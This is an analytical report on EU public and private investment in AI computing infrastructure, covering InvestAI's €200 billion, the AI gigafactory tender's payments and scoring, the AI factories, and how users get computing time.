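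This is Tinbergen's problem of pursuing two goals with a single instrument, because an export licence cannot both supply a customer and deny it the chips. Officials can compromise on the number of chips, as they did when they approved a quarter of the request. But that number depends on how they weigh Nvidia's sales against China's progress, and they have not published those weights.

### Revenue as a guide

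The American government's stated objectives are not much clearer than the EU's. This vagueness has hindered the construction of data centres less in the United States, because companies there have their own targets and can decide what to build without an official definition of dominance.

Amazon's management told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. The forecast may be wrong, but it includes figures and dates, and managers will have to explain a miss. It also helps employees make smaller decisions, such as choosing between two data centre sites by comparing what each would cost and earn. Companies can correct their plans quickly, too. In the same month, Meta raised the lower end of its spending forecast by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion because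 suppliers were late. The EU, by contrast, did not revise its AI investment target for years after 2018.

The companies could still be wrong, because they watch each other closely and could all overestimate demand at once. The advantage of a revenue target is that the people who lose money on a mistake usually find out within a few years.

A revenue target leaves out whatever customers do not pay for. People who live near a data centre bear some of its noise and pollution, and in a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. By the summer, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, according to Pew figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. A revenue target also leaves out basic research, since a university laboratory cannot outbid a bank for computing time. It can leave out security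 too, as Nvidia had a commercial reason to sell to China whatever the effect on the military balance. Cloud companies also profit when customers find it hard to leave, but European governments want to reduce that dependence.

Public programmes can fill gaps like these, but officials first have to decide which gap each programme should fill. Copying the scale of American companies would not help Europe make that decision, because those companies never had to make it.

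### What is in InvestAI's €200 billion

Three-quarters of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in Paris is private money that a group of companies and investors had pledged the day before. The total included €20 billion for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

| Part of the announcement | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
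|---|---|---|
| European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | Private money over five years, which no public body controls |
| The Commission's own part | €50 billion | Initial EU money from existing programmes |
| Gigafactories, within the €50 billion | €20 billion | The plan is now €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money |
| EU contribution that the 2026 regulation allows | Up to €4.12 billion | About €1 billion firm when the tender opened |

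The European AI Champions Initiative has more than 60 corporate members. They include Airbus, ASML, Siemens and Mistral, and the investment company General Catalyst leads the group, BusinessDay reported. International investors had "earmarked" the €150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years, according to Fortune (2025). That is an average of €30 billion a year if they spend all of it. However, earmarking the money does not contractually commit investors to spend it, nor does it separate new investment from existing plans. An investor who already meant to buy shares in Mistral could count the purchase towards the pledge.

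Little of the public money was new either. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future* (2026) traced how €50 billion in the speech became €20 billion for gigafactories and then €4.12 billion in law. The last sum comes from three existing EU programmes, for research, digital technology and digital networks. It is extra money for computing centres but a transfer within the EU budget, so those programmes have less to spend on other things.

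The Commission now hopes private investors will add €20 billion to the public money for gigafactories, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC cannot have spent much of the public share yet, because the tender is still under way. Investors have no doubt spent some of the €150 billion, but crediting InvestAI with that spending would require evidence that they would have invested less without the pledge.

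Headline investment figures can be inflated in the United States as well as in Europe. Stargate's $500 billion, for example, was also a statement of intent. But the large American companies report their capital spending every quarter, so anyone can compare it with their forecasts. InvestAI is much harder to check because it combines the plans of many investors with several public budgets.

### How far companies shape the European programme

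Companies also helped to set the agenda in Europe. EU Startups' *Europe's AI push* (2025) reports that when the Champions Initiative started, its members called for simpler AI rules and more investment. The Commission announced InvestAI the next day, and nine months later it proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. This sequence does not prove that industry caused either decision, since Draghi had already recommended more investment and lighter rules, and officials can agree with companies for good reasons. But officials do not seem to have designed the programme alone.

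Private consortia will pay most of the cost of the gigafactories, so Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that the EU becomes "a minority tenant" in them. "Minority owner" would be more accurate, because Open Future explains that the EU receives a share of the computing equipment in proportion to its contribution and keeps it for at least five years. Either way, private partners control most of the capacity.

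European officials have no part in some of the most important choices about European AI. In 2025 Nvidia expanded its investments in European AI companies, and its portfolio includes the model developers Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs. Open Future points out that Nvidia also helps European developers adapt their models to its chips. Nvidia's managers in California therefore influence which European developers grow and what hardware they depend on. These managers have a clear objective, which is to sell more chips rather than to strengthen European sovereignty.

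### The de-risking state

In *The Wall Street Consensus* (2021) and later work, the economist Daniela Gabor describes a "de-risking state", a government that works mainly through private investors and pursues public aims by making their investments safer or more profitable. Such a state might guarantee a loan or promise a minimum income to the builder of a wind farm. Gabor's main objections are that the public takes on losses while investors keep the profits, and that investors keep the power to decide what gets built, because a government that needs their money cannot demand much in return. Gabor was writing mostly about infrastructure and green investment, but the argument also applies to computing centres.

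An invented example shows how it works. A consortium is considering a centre that costs €4 billion. It will be worth €6 billion if demand is strong and €2 billion if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. The consortium's expected profit, in billions of euros, is:

½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0

It does not build. The government then offers to cover half of any loss, which changes the sum to:

½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5

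The consortium now expects to make €0.5 billion. The public expects to lose the same amount, because it pays €1 billion if demand is weak and receives nothing if demand is strong. Gabor criticises this arrangement.

The government could instead promise to buy €1 billion of computing time regardless of demand. If demand is weak, this raises the centre's value from €2 billion to €3 billion. If demand is strong, public use displaces other customers and the value stays at €6 billion. The consortium's expected profit is again €0.5 billion, but this time the public gets computing time in return. The promise is an ordinary purchase if hospitals and laboratories need that time, and in effect a subsidy if the machines stand idle.

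Defenders of purchase commitments regard them as a normal way to create a market. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster argued for using them for medicines in *Strong Medicine* (2004), and in 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The American military and space programmes bought nearly all the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, before there was much of a civilian market. These purchases reduced investors' risk, but few people would say the buyers surrendered control to the sellers.

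Those buyers knew what they wanted, however. The vaccines had to meet a standard for safety and effectiveness, and the circuits had to work in a missile or a spacecraft. Gabor's criticism therefore applies most strongly when a government promises to buy something before deciding how to use it. EuroHPC has set conditions on ownership and security, which is more discipline than governments impose in Gabor's weakest cases, but it is much less settled on how to use the computing time. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou report a related doubt from Charlotte Ducuing, a panellist at their Amsterdam discussion, who thought contracts and investment schemes were poorly suited to shaping demand and access deliberately.

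### The cases side by side

Governments in both the United States and Europe mostly set broad goals and leave companies to propose the projects. In the table below, the most government-led case involving a private company is American, and the largest European sum is entirely private. The American companies can usually go ahead with their own money once they have permits and power, while Europe's gigafactory consortia have to wait for a tender, a national budget and a vote by EuroHPC's board. A vague public objective therefore affects more decisions about a gigafactory than about an Amazon data centre.

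| Case | Who sets the goal? | Who picks the projects? | Who pays and bears the loss? | Who owns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | The companies | The companies | Shareholders first, then lenders | Mostly the companies |
| Stargate (US) | OpenAI and its partners, with White House support | The companies, if they get permits | Private investors and lenders | Oracle, SoftBank's energy company and others, depending on the site |
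| Intel stake (US) | Federal government | Federal government chose the company; Intel chooses its factories | Taxpayers and other shareholders | Private shareholders, with 9.9% for the government |
| Genesis Mission (US) | President and Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Mainly taxpayers | Mainly the federal government |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Federal government | Officials, from researchers' proposals | Taxpayers and corporate donors | Suppliers keep the computers; researchers keep their findings |
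| European AI Champions Initiative | Companies and investors | Each investor | Investors | Investors |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | EU institutions in outline, consortia in detail | EuroHPC, from consortia's bids | Consortia for about two-thirds of construction and all running costs; taxpayers for the rest | Consortia, with a public minority share |

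## Public money for the AI gigafactories

The Commission originally gave the gigafactories one purpose, to train "very large" AI models. In February 2025 it announced four of them, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. Its officials compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that none of them would build alone. By April the Commission was planning up to five gigafactories.

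The Commission then asked who might want to build a gigafactory. By the end of June it had received 76 expressions of interest (77 by some counts) for 60 sites in 16 countries. These were not binding, so they were weak evidence that Europe needed many sites or could pay for them, but they did show that many companies and regions wanted to host one. After this strong response, the EU raised the number of sites it would fund to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

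The programme's purpose widened as the number grew. When the Council of the European Union adopted the gigafactory regulation in January 2026, ministers still relied heavily on frontier models to justify it. They wrote in the preamble that the next generation would need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories hold. But the regulation's articles cover every stage in a model's life. They also list three activities for the programme: providing computing infrastructure, enabling new AI products, and "ensuring" Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty. The third is really an outcome that might follow from the other two.

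| Date | Main stated purpose | Planned sites |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Training very large models | Four, with about 100,000 of the latest chips each |
| April 2025 | Leading the next wave of advanced models | Up to five, with more than 100,000 processors each |
| January 2026 | Everything from development to large-scale use | No number; each at least three to four times the size of the best AI factory |
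| July 2026 | Training, fine-tuning and running models for researchers, public bodies and companies, especially small ones | Up to seven, equal to at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100 chips each |

The change may well be sensible, because a centre built only for training could stand half idle between large projects, and Europe has few developers with projects of that size. But the objectives in the July call don't specify how many models should be trained or users served, so it will be hard to tell whether the broad programme worked better than the narrow one would have.

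### How the payments work

The regulation let EuroHPC spend the EU's money either by helping to pay for each site's computers and owning a share of them, or by promising to buy computing time of equivalent value. In EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), it chose to buy computing time. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou's phrase "minority tenant" therefore fits the tender better than "minority owner".

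The money moves in five steps:

1. Each consortium submits a plan for its site and a price per chip per hour for public users.
2. EuroHPC signs a framework contract of about six and a half years with each winner, together with a first order for computing time.
3. The consortium has up to 18 months to build the first phase. It receives no payments for computing time during this period.
4. Once the site has passed a technical audit, EuroHPC and the participating governments pay in instalments for five years.
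5. If the next EU budget provides the money, they place further orders, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size.

Buying computing time protects taxpayers better than a construction grant would. If a consortium went bankrupt halfway through building, or its machines failed the audit, the public buyers would not yet have paid for any computing time. EuroHPC can also learn from the first phase before it orders the second, and later orders depend on whether the consortium has met its obligations. Lindblom would probably have approved of ordering in phases, because he worried about large steps that nobody could correct.

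The drawback is that the public money is a stream of income that starts only when a centre opens. Officials usually describe the programme as €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money, which sounds as if the two arrive together. But if all €30 billion is to go into building and equipping the sites, private investors and lenders have to put up the full amount at the start and then recover about a third of it from public customers.

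The public also takes on some of the risk that computing gets cheaper. The first order has a price agreed in advance, and the payments run for five years whatever happens to the market. For later orders, EuroHPC will adjust 80% of the price for inflation and for the going rate to rent leading chips, and leave the other 20% unchanged. Suppose that rental rates halve and there is no inflation. The new price, as a share of the old one, is:

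0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6

Public users would then pay 60% of the original price, while the market rate had fallen to 50%. This is a modest example of what Gabor calls de-risking. In return, EuroHPC expects the kind of discount that large, long-term customers usually get, and it gives price considerable weight when comparing bids.

### What the sums add up to

The tender has two lots, or categories of contract. In both, each site has a first phase with firm EU money and a second phase without it.

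| | Lot 1: four medium sites | Lot 2: three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size in the second phase (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Maximum EU money per site | €500 million | €1 billion |

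The firm EU money comes to:

4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

The rest comes to:

4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

Participating states must at least match both sums, which produces the official total of €10 billion.

The €4 billion depends on the next seven-year budget and on several other conditions listed by EuroHPC JU, including the creation of a successor to EuroHPC itself. Bidders nevertheless have to assume in their business plans that the full amount will arrive and that governments will match it. This makes the bids easier to compare, but every consortium's forecasts are based on money that nobody has approved.

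The 17% cap on the EU's share receives less attention. It applies only to spending on computing equipment, which includes chips, networks, racks, the cooling they need and software, but not land or buildings. To draw the full €1 billion, a large site would need equipment worth:

€1 billion ÷ 0.17 = €5.9 billion

EuroHPC estimates that developing, deploying and operating a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. A €5 billion site could receive at most €850 million from the EU, even if all €5 billion went on computing equipment.

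The programme as a whole has the same problem. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to buy €29.4 billion of equipment. Out of a total of €30 billion, that would leave €600 million for seven buildings, their grid connections and everything else. Either private investors will have to contribute well over €20 billion, as the Commission hopes they will, or the EU will spend less than €5 billion.

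The firm orders are also small compared with the projects they are supposed to make financeable. Including national money, they total at least €400 million for a large site and €200 million for a medium one, or 8–10% and 4–5% of the estimated cost of €4–5 billion per site. The orders matter more to the first phase, which will cost less, and a bank may be willing to lend for that alone. It has much less reason to finance the expansion before the next EU budget passes.

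### How large a gigafactory has to be

The minimum sizes are smaller than they look, because newer chips are much faster than the H100. In the conversion table from EuroHPC JU, one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system counts as 7.26 H100s. A large site could therefore reach the minimum with:

100,000 ÷ 7.26 ≈ 13,800 chips

The seven sites together must reach 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 83,000 Vera Rubin chips. In 2025 the Commission was talking about 100,000 chips for a single site. The comparison is slightly unfair, because users care about computing power rather than the number of chips, and officials may have meant H100-class chips. Still, a figure of 100,000 that stays the same for two years becomes easier to reach with each generation of hardware.

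The minimum also comes from an odd benchmark. EuroHPC set it at three to four times the capacity of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with the power of about 24,000 H100s. That comparison shows that a gigafactory would be large by European standards, but not whether it would be large enough to train a frontier model in 2028. By the end of that year, the Stargate site in New Mexico is due to have more than eight times the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. European developers may be able to build good models with far less computing power, as smaller companies often have, but that would weaken the case for concentrating so many chips in one place.

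The electricity requirements give a similar picture. At full size, medium sites must support at least 120 megawatts of computing equipment and large ones 150:

4 × 120 + 3 × 150 = 930 megawatts

Epoch AI estimated in September that a single American site, Colossus 2, already had 946 megawatts of capacity (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

The minimums for power and computing do not match well. EuroHPC's table includes an AMD chip that uses up to 2,500 watts and counts as 6.8 H100s. A large site would need about 14,700 of these chips to meet the computing minimum, and they would draw roughly 37 megawatts, a quarter of the required 150. Memory, networks and other equipment would use more power, but probably not enough to close the gap. EuroHPC lets bidders argue for a lower power figure. A consortium that builds a site with the full 150 megawatts could install several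 times the minimum computing power, if it has the money and the customers.

### What the public will buy

The services EuroHPC JU is buying are the clearest evidence of what the gigafactories are for. It divides these services into three layers. The first is direct access to the machines for expert teams. The second adds software tools for scientists and developers who want to train or adapt models without managing the hardware. The third consists of finished products, such as ready-to-use models, translation and document analysis, which EuroHPC JU considers particularly relevant to public administrations and small firms that have no AI specialists.

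In the first order, finished products account for 50% of the computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones. If an hour cost the same in every layer, they would take up €440 million of the first €1 billion of EU money:

4 × €50 million + 3 × €80 million = €440 million

Finished products will probably take a larger share of the bill than of the hours, because they cost more per hour. In one of EuroHPC's worked examples, an hour costs €3.50 for finished products (the third layer) and €2.50 for the second layer. If the hours were split equally between the two, finished products would account for 58% of the bill.

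These percentages are the closest the programme comes to explicitly ranking its aims, and they give the adoption of AI almost the same weight as its development. EuroHPC can change each share by up to 10% in the first order and more freely afterwards. That flexibility is reasonable, since nobody knows what local governments will want from AI in 2031.

Frontier training, the original purpose, has weaker guarantees of access. If public buyers need a very large block of chips at once, for example to train a foundation model, the operator must provide it only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". The regulation also allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to the winners of the EU's competitions for open frontier models, but it does not reserve any amount for them. A team that needed half a site for three months would have to negotiate for it alongside the operator's paying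 customers.

The argument for the sites does not match the order. The need to train large models in one place justifies a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents. An office that wants to summarise planning applications does not need that scale. Large sites may still be cheaper per hour, and one contract can serve many kinds of user. But if finished products are nearly half of what the public wants, EuroHPC could have bought that half from much smaller suppliers.

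### How EuroHPC will choose the winners

EuroHPC's scoring rules settle how much each aim counts against the others. Experts first mark a bid's quality:

Quality = 0.4 × technical merit + 0.2 × impact + 0.4 × financial feasibility

The final score then brings in the size of the site, the services it offers to the public, and the price:

Final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

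Each element is marked out of 100. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives each criterion's share of the final score.

| Criterion | Share of final score | Aim that it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Price, adjusted for the speed of the chips | 25% | Value for public money |
| Financial feasibility | 20% | Commercial survival |
| Technical merit | 20% | A fast, secure and efficient site |
| Amount of computing power | 12.5% | Scale |
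| Services for public users | 12.5% | Adoption and development |
| EU added value, including sovereignty | 6% | Independence |
| Effect on Europe's AI sector and skills | 4% | Competitiveness |

Price and financial feasibility together make up 45% of the score. This weighting is sensible if the main danger is that a site is left unfinished or costs too much. Within technical merit, tests of how fast the machines train and run large models count for 3% of the total score, and environmental performance counts for 2%. No criterion specifically rewards a consortium for having a developer ready to train a frontier model, although such a customer would strengthen its business plan.

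Sovereignty is prominent in the text of the call, but it has little weight in the ranking. Imagine two bids that are identical except in two respects. The first gets full marks, 60 out of 60, for added value and sovereignty, and the second gets the minimum of 35. That puts the first bid ahead by:

25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 points

The second bid is the cheapest in the competition, and the first costs 12% more. The cheapest bid gets 100 for price, and the first gets 100 ÷ 1.12, or 89.3. That puts the second bid ahead by:

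10.7 × 0.25 = 2.7 points

The cheaper bid wins. A price difference of about 11% is enough to cancel the whole gap between barely acceptable and perfect.

EuroHPC can fairly answer that it enforces much of its sovereignty policy through conditions that every bidder must meet, such as having a coordinator under European control. Some of the technical marks also depend on secure European operation. Setting a minimum for one aim and then maximising the others is a familiar approach in economics. However, it gives a consortium little to gain by going far beyond the minimum, for instance by adopting European chips early.

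A large site that plans for 200,000 H100-equivalents in its second phase scores five points more than one that plans for 100,000, which is twice the largest possible gain from sovereignty. Plans above 200,000 earn no extra points. Since newer chips count for more, a consortium can earn these points by buying the latest models, and it can also get more EU money by spending more on equipment. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in November that Brussels was now demanding more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive ones.

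EuroHPC also gives some support to regional balance. It promises a higher impact score to a project in several countries if it convincingly strengthens more national AI sectors, but this can affect only part of the 4% in the last row of the table.

National budgets matter much more, because EuroHPC cannot choose a bid without a firm funding commitment from the host country. If the two best bids in Europe were both German and Germany had promised to fund only one, the second would lose to a lower-ranked bid from a country with money left. EuroHPC's executive director may also propose that the Governing Board depart from the experts' ranking. The formula is therefore a better guide to what EuroHPC values than to which bids will win.

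Bidders get marks for objectives that are "clear, well-defined, ambitious" and in line with the goals of the call. These marks are one part of a criterion worth 1.6% of the final score.

### Customers for the rest

The public buyers will use only a minority of each site. The EU and the host governments together would normally spend up to 34% of the cost of the computing equipment, but the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff, buildings and profit. If those other costs came to half as much as the equipment, for example, the public would get about 23% of the computing time:

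0.34 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.23

The consortium would have to sell the other three-quarters, or leave it idle.

EuroHPC mostly leaves it to the bidders to show that these customers exist. They must analyse the market and provide evidence of interest, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. This has an advantage over a forecast by officials, because a consortium that misjudges demand loses its own money. But a letter of intent is easy to sign, and the whole criterion for business model and market strategy is worth 5% of the final score. EuroHPC also requires little experience. A consortium must have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, a thirtieth of what a large gigafactory needs, and earned at least €5 million from such services in three years. A stricter requirement might have excluded many European companies, whose lack of experience is part of the problem the programme is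 trying to solve.

American hyperscalers are the easiest customers to find, for the same reasons that EuroHPC exempted them from most of its sovereignty terms. A consortium that signs one will look safer to a lender and may score better on financial feasibility, but it will have less capacity left for the European companies that officials had in mind. The quality of bidders' plans to widen their customer base will probably be a better guide to who the sites will serve than anything in the call.

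The regulation makes the EU's computing time free for public bodies, for industrial research funded by certain EU programmes, and for innovation by small and fast-growing firms. Demand from these users will be hard to interpret, because a full schedule would show only that they wanted the computing time when it was free.

Free computing time also has to be rationed. EU-funded research projects get reserved capacity and priority in the schedule. The Governing Board sets the other rules and must step in if one type of user gets far too much time relative to demand. Operators will report each January on how the EU's time was used, which will give officials good figures on use but not necessarily on outcomes.

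### Bidders and deadlines

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1, the medium sites, to 4 February 2027 to suit national budgets, and kept the December date for Lot 2, the large sites. At the end of November the Spanish news agency Europa Press, in a report carried by El Derecho, cited sources who said that the Lot 2 deadline had also moved, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare. The delay is now twelve weeks for the medium sites and almost seven for the large ones.

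Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the first extension came after the Commission had received no bids. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the deadline was still three weeks away and consortia preparing projects worth billions have good reason to use all the time they have. Anyone who did submit early had to start again, because EuroHPC JU discarded all drafts and completed bids in its system when it split the deadlines.

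Governments were supposed to commit their money before the call opened, but the list of national commitments was still blank in the specifications dated 28 July, two days before the opening. Lot 1 has been delayed longer, even though it requires only half as much national money per site.

The Council of the European Union allowed governments to pay their share from what remained of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. To do so, they had to transfer the money irrevocably to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, ten weeks before any bid was due. If a government's preferred gigafactory then lost the competition, the money could still go to that site or to another investment in AI or quantum technology. A government with unspent recovery money could therefore commit it before knowing what it would fund.

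Two consortia have made their membership public. The Spanish one, which is bidding for a large site, consists of the national government, the government of Catalonia, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI firm Multiverse Computing. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

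Spain also illustrates the uncertainty about the second phase. According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million to the first phase, the minimum for a large site, and Spain has secured another €50 million for the second. They would need €800 million to draw the maximum EU funding in that phase. The two governments had not reached an agreement on the project by late October.

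The other group, AI Gigafactory Northern, brings together Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. It plans to link sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia) and Valmiera (Latvia) with a fourth in Sweden, whose location it has not chosen (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nokia would supply the network connecting the sites. The project is a good test of the rules on spreading a gigafactory across borders. It could do well on regional balance, and it would give several small countries a site that none could easily support alone.

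Economía Digital also names Germany, Italy and Greece as Spain's rivals. Even if each of them bids, there would be far fewer bids than the 76 expressions of interest, although many of the respondents may have merged or joined larger groups. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. A consortium that signed its contract that spring and used the full 18 months would open its first phase in the autumn of 2028, more than three and a half years after von der Leyen's announcement in Paris.

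## Public money for AI factories and research

European developers who want free computing time will mostly have to get it from the AI factories until the first gigafactory opens, probably in autumn 2028. EuroHPC has chosen 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Poland and Spain. It has also chosen 13 "antennas", offices in countries such as Belgium, Ireland and Serbia that help local users and connect them to a factory's computer elsewhere. Factories and antennas have together mobilised €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), and plan 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade.

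The better-known figure of €10 billion covers all EU-backed supercomputing from 2021 to 2027, including machines that EuroHPC ordered before AI factories were proposed. Open Future's *From AI Factories to Public Value* (April 2025) described the Commission as raising the AI factories' budget from €2 billion to €10 billion. Some of that increase probably came from including more kinds of spending in the total.

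The EU and the host countries split the cost. The table gives purchase costs from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), which does not list costs for the new AI machines separately.

| Type of machine | Purchase cost | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|
| First large and medium-sized supercomputers | €510.0 million | €240.0 million (47%) |
| Exascale machines, the largest class | €567.8 million | €283.9 million (50%) |
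| Mid-range machines and upgrades | €153.1 million | €53.6 million (35%) |

EuroHPC also pays half the running costs of the larger machines and 35% for mid-range ones.

A site can be an AI factory before it has an AI computer. In January 2026, three of the 19 were relying on supercomputers that EuroHPC had already planned for general science, six were offering older machines while they bought new ones, and ten were still waiting for their first machine. Progress since then has been uneven. EuroHPC has picked a supplier for the new machine in Finland, but it did not publish its decision to open the tender for the one in Poznań until November 2026, some 20 months after choosing the site (EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists both decisions). The Commission aimed to have at least 13 factories in operation in 2026. Whether it has met that target depends on whether a site offering a help desk and a share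 of an older computer counts as a factory.

### JUPITER and two kinds of supercomputer

The largest machine in the network is JUPITER, at a research centre in Jülich, western Germany. It has about 6,000 servers, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips. A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100 generation, so JUPITER has roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 it came fifth in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

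The TOP500 test measures a kind of arithmetic that AI developers hardly use. A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates each cell's state again and again, so small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Scientists therefore store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 digits. Training an AI model needs much less precision, because each step only nudges the model's internal numbers in roughly the right direction. Developers mostly use 16 or even 8 bits, and chips handle short numbers much faster. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and about 990 trillion 16-bit ones. For 24,000 chips, the theoretical maximum is:

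24,000 × 67 trillion ≈ 1.6 billion billion 64-bit operations a second

24,000 × 990 trillion ≈ 24 billion billion 16-bit operations a second

JUPITER is useful for both AI and scientific simulation because Nvidia's H100 generation of chips is good at both. EuroHPC may find that combination harder to buy in future. Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit speed in its B300 chip to make room for AI work, so a host that wants the best performance on both chatbots and climate models may have to buy two different machines.

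The two groups also use computers differently. On a scientific supercomputer, a user submits a job, waits in a queue and gets some nodes for a fixed time. This suits simulations and is tolerable for training models, because developers can save their progress and resume later. It does not work for a start-up that has to answer customers' requests at any hour. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), a study for the think tank interface, concluded that the factories suit research, prototypes and fine-tuning, but cannot match commercial clouds, where customers can buy more capacity immediately.

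How large a model could JUPITER train? The European Commission has described sites with up to 25,000 chips as capable only of "middle-range" models. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the best open models of 2024. If JUPITER did nothing else, the same run would take:

30.84 million ÷ (24,000 × 24 hours) ≈ 54 days

So the hardware could have trained a leading open model of two years ago, but only if no one else had used it for nearly eight weeks. In practice, its users have trained smaller models. The Latvian company Tilde used JUPITER and the Finnish supercomputer LUMI to train a language model with just over 30 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

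### How to apply for computing time

EuroHPC has separate routes for companies and scientists to get computing time. Companies' time is measured in GPU hours (one AI chip for one hour), while most researchers' time is measured in node hours, each equal to four GPU hours on a machine like JUPITER. The size limits below come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre.

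| Route | Intended users | Size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups and small firms new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | About 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, public bodies, and firms in EU projects | 20,000–90,000 node hours | About 1 month after a cut-off date |
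| Regular | Large research projects of any kind | Varies by machine | 4 months after a cut-off date |
| Extreme Scale | Research projects that need much of a machine | Varies by machine | 6 months after a cut-off date |

A start-up of four people that wants to adapt an existing model to read X-rays of dogs could apply for Playground access by filling in a short form and naming one machine. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, officials check that the firm is eligible and the job is technically possible, then serve applicants in order of arrival without comparing their merits. If the most popular chips have run out, the start-up has to pick others. It gets enough computing time to run eight chips for 26 days and has up to three months to use it. At €2.50 per chip per hour, a price from one of EuroHPC's worked examples for the gigafactories, the award is worth €12,500.

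A software company with 60 employees and its own model would probably want the Large Scale route. Applications close twice a month, and experts then assess them. Winners of the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU competition for young companies, skip this evaluation and get priority, according to ADR Association (2025). The maximum award would cover 1,000 chips for 100 days, worth about €6 million at the same price. That is generous for a small firm, but about a thirteenth of what Meta spent on Llama.

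Computing time is free for small firms that work on AI. Other companies can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*.

A university group studying proteins would apply through the AI for Science route. Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan, according to EuroHPC JU. Awards lasted six months in 2025 and now last twelve. The largest is 90,000 node hours, or 360,000 GPU hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, which is less than a sixth of what a company can get. A group that needs more can apply through the Extreme Scale route, but this has only two cut-off dates a year. A group that has just missed one may wait a year for an answer, and its model could be out of date by then.

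Behind these routes is a division of time that few applicants ever see. EuroHPC hands out between 35% and 50% of the capacity of its older machines, according to IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*, and the host countries distribute the rest under their own rules. The industrial AI routes may take up to 30% of EuroHPC's part. On a machine where that part is half:

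0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

At most 15% of such a machine is therefore open to start-ups through EuroHPC, though a host can give them some of its own computing time. The cap is one of the few figures officials have set for the balance between science and business. The speeches about an AI continent put start-ups first and do not mention the cap.

### What the usage figures show

Between December 2021, when the first machines opened, and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. These figures cover weather, physics and chemistry projects as well as AI. They do not show how many applicants EuroHPC turned down or how many of the awarded hours the projects used.

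Some hosts publish more about how their machines are used. Cineca, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, reports in *Hardware Utilization* that its three clusters were available 95% of the time in 2025, that users kept them about 73% busy, and that AI projects received the largest share of the resources. The 73% is probably ordinary for a shared machine rather than a sign that Italy bought too much, because a job that needs 500 nodes has to wait while smaller jobs finish, and the nodes that free up first stand idle in the meantime. The figure also covers older clusters that may be less popular than Leonardo.

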